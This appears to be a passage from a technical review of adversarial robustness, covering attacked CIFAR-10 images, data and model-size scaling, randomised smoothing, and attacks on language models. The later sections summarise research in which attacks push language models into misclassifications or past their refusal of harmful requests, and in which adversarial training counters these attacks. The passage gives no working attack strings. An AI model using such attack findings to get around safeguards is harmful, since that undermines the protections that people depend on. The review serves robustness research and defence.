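### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To investigate why 90% accuracy might be the limit for any classifier, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, about 25% lower than on the original images, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

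An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like something else, such as a different animal. The rest showed no clear object.

An adversarial example should keep its true label, but limiting the norm of the perturbation only approximately ensures this. The approximation does little harm for an ordinary network, because tiny changes that look meaningless are enough to fool it. A robust network is unaffected by most such changes, so an attack has to use the largest perturbation allowed and make the image resemble another class. As networks improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will therefore be on images whose true label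 has changed.

Changing colour values by at most 0.031 can turn some CIFAR-10 test images into pictures that people assign to another class. This weakens the argument that the classes are well separated, which draws on Yang and colleagues' finding that training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value. That finding covers only images in the dataset, and other possible images of a different class can be much closer.

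Invalid images explain less of the robustness problem than the matching figures of 90% suggest. They make up 7.3% of the test set, and the estimated human error of 9.5% also includes mistakes people would make on such small pictures even without an attack. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human estimate is also generous, because the attack targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes that would most mislead a person. It is based on only three people, all from the research team.

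### How much data robust classification needs

Prach and Lampert (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) argue that current robust networks are limited mainly by a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues had shown that learning a robust classifier can require about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as learning an accurate one, where $d$ is the input dimension. Prach and Lampert prove that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with $d$, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

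For 50,000 training examples, their construction needs only 23 inputs per example. The first 22 are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of $+1$ or $-1$ to each of the $2^{22}$ (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last input is the label multiplied by a very small number $\delta$.

A classifier that uses only the last input is always right, but it needs a gain of $1/\delta$ to turn that input into a score of ordinary size. An attacker who can perturb inputs by $\delta$ can set the last input to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule for the first 22 inputs. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the label of one combination gives no information about the label of any other. Averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy.

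High gain here compensates for not knowing the rule. Someone who knew the rule could ignore the last input and still be perfectly accurate, but a learner with 50,000 examples must sacrifice either accuracy or robustness.

Real images have more regular patterns than an arbitrary rule, so the theorem doesn't show how much data they require. Prach and Lampert tested this by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

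The same experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggests that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the amount of training data grows. It stays near chance with very little data, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens as it approaches 100%. CIFAR-10 seems to be on the steep part. With long enough training, a plain fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutions help a lot in ordinary image classification.

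The poor results were not due to a lack of parameters, because after 3,000 passes through the training images, the fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on them, even at a radius of 1. It did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is far more data. This agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that the best network size and dataset size grow together.

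### Faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert also looked in real images for a counterpart to the small last input. They split CIFAR-10 into its 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained standard networks on images that kept only some of these components.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of a standard network |
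|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% |

The directions with the most variation predict the class poorly, while directions with little variation are very informative. Goh had found no single principal direction in pictures of trucks and frogs that was both useful and non-robust. Here, a network could combine thousands of principal directions nonlinearly.

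An attacker can erase much of this faint signal. If colour values typically differ from their averages by 0.25, an image lies about 14 from the average image. Its last 1,024 components have a combined length of only 0.2, less than half the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. All the components from 513 onwards have a combined length of about 2, and the usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of length up to 1.74. A network has to amplify such a small signal to classify images by it.

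A robust network that Prach and Lampert trained on the images in the last row of the table reached only 35% robust accuracy on test images. With all the components, one of their architectures reached 61.7% certified accuracy when trained for robustness and 93.2% clean accuracy when trained for accuracy. The middle components, 17 to 512, therefore seem to contain most of what a robust classifier can learn from this amount of data.

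This is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 contains weak but predictive patterns, which the comparison with gain requires. It does not prove that a network trained on complete images relies on them, since the network could use the stronger components instead. The experiments with relabelled images are better evidence on that point.

### Larger networks with ordinary training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models, most of which were not trained for robustness. They had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once they are altered, fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data.

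Larger models usually also had more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors in one formula, the effect of model size was 12.5 points and the effect of data only 0.5. Data quality may matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%, while some models trained on billions of web images did worse. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the 12.5 points can't all be attributed to size.

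The attack success rate is an average over six kinds of change: random shifts in colour and contrast, two kinds of geometric mask, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the objects. These figures do not measure worst-case robustness, because none of the tests uses a model's gradients to search for the most damaging change, and none limits the size of the change. A model can become better at recognising masked or blurred objects and still be fooled by a tiny change in the right direction.

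Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based tests of whether the trend holds. The worst-case results for standard networks described earlier give little reason to expect that it will, since attacks at the usual perturbation budgets fooled networks of different sizes almost every time. But none of those experiments varied size alone, and accuracies so close to zero could hide modest differences in robustness.

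### More computation for each answer

A classifier can also spend more computation on each image. In randomised smoothing, which Prach and Lampert describe as one of the three main lines of defence, a program adds random Gaussian noise to the image, runs the network, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The answer is the class that the network gives most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, no change smaller than

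$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over noise smooths out steep slopes, so smoothing in effect lowers the sensitivity of a finished network.

Running the network more times increases the guaranteed radius only slowly. Suppose $\sigma=1/8$ and the network gives the same answer in all of 1,000 runs. With 99.9% confidence, $p_1$ is at least 0.993, and the guaranteed radius is 0.31. If it gives the same answer in all of 100,000 runs, the radius is 0.48, which is only about one and a half times as large for a hundred times the computation. If the network often changes its answer under noise, extra runs only make the estimate of $p_1$ more precise.

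Randomness during testing can also make a defence look better than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a method that combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Stronger attacks reduced its robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget from a claimed 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The randomness and the averaging had hidden the gradients that attacks follow, much as the flat output of the PDF detector did a decade earlier. Evaluations can also understate robustness. A bug in an earlier version of this evaluation produced image changes ten times larger than the budget allowed.

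### Why a Lipschitz constant is hard to apply to text

These image results all depend on a budget that limits the size of a change to the input. Text has no equally natural measure of that size. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove one token.

If the distance between two texts is the number of changed tokens, the Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the output per token. Any model that handles negation correctly will have a large constant, because a single token can reverse the meaning of a text. Suppose a model gives a score of 2 to a review that calls a film "good" and a score of $-2$ once the word "not" comes before it. Both scores are right, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 4 per token. The first review is only 2 above the boundary, so the constant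 guarantees its label only for changes of less than half a token, and the smallest possible change is one token.

The alternative is to measure distances between the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. These distances have no fixed scale. Multiplying all the token vectors by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves the model's output for every text unchanged, but makes its Lipschitz constant with respect to the vectors ten times smaller. Most points between the vectors also correspond to no text, so high sensitivity there may be harmless. As described earlier, standard self-attention also has no global Lipschitz constant.

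Researchers cannot check every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. They usually measure how often attacks succeed and how much computation the attacks take. This measures an attack's strength by the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change to the input, so the success rates are not comparable with robust accuracy on images.

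### Language models with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured attack success on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They adapted the models to six classification tasks, such as recognising spam and judging whether a film review is positive. As on images, attack success counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. They designed two of the tasks so that an attack could not change the right answer, and checked samples from the other four by hand.

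Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task comparing the lengths of two words. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on recognising harmless answers, but not on spam.

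Accuracy alone doesn't explain these differences. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of ordinary spam examples correctly and the largest at least 99%, so increasing size could improve accuracy only slightly. On the word-length task, accuracy rose from about 88% to 96% while robustness stayed the same.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests under attack, and found that larger models were consistently more robust. But unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learned more from it.

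Their own adversarial training worked quickly at every model size. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation overall, because each round takes more. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it, but adversarial training didn't widen it.

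Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved during this training. Adversarial training on images nearly always lowers it, as the comparison with gain predicts. One possible explanation, which Howe and colleagues did not test, is that these attacks use inputs unlike anything in ordinary text, so a model can learn to ignore them without giving up useful patterns.

The robustness also carried over partly to other attacks. Models of every size resisted a weaker attack not used in training. Larger models were more robust to a moderately different kind of attack, but no model reliably resisted one that differed more.

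### Attackers with more computation

Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. For each Pythia model on the spam task, plotting attack computation against adversarial training computation on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line with a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the defender's computation would only double the computation the attacker needs. At any fixed model size they studied, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their computation.

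Increasing model size shifts the line in the defender's favour. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Pythia model has fewer than 12 billion parameters and the attack used in training was not the most efficient choice. More efficient adversarial training might also change the slopes.

Language models can also use more computation on each answer. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this can reliably improve robustness. Because the method works on a model that is already trained, it would be an important exception if the improvement also held against attackers who adapt to it. But resisting a given set of attacks does not bound the worst case, and attackers can use more computation too.

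Under ordinary training, size alone has no reliable effect on vulnerability to attackers who search for weaknesses. It helps on some language tasks and not on others, and the steady improvement across image models comes from tests without such a search. Size and data help much more consistently when training penalises sensitivity, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained models and the largest versions of LipNeXt. This is likely because ordinary training does not discourage a larger network from using faint patterns that predict the label. Robust training prevents the network from relying on those patterns, so it needs more examples, and eventually more parameters, to learn the harder patterns that remain.
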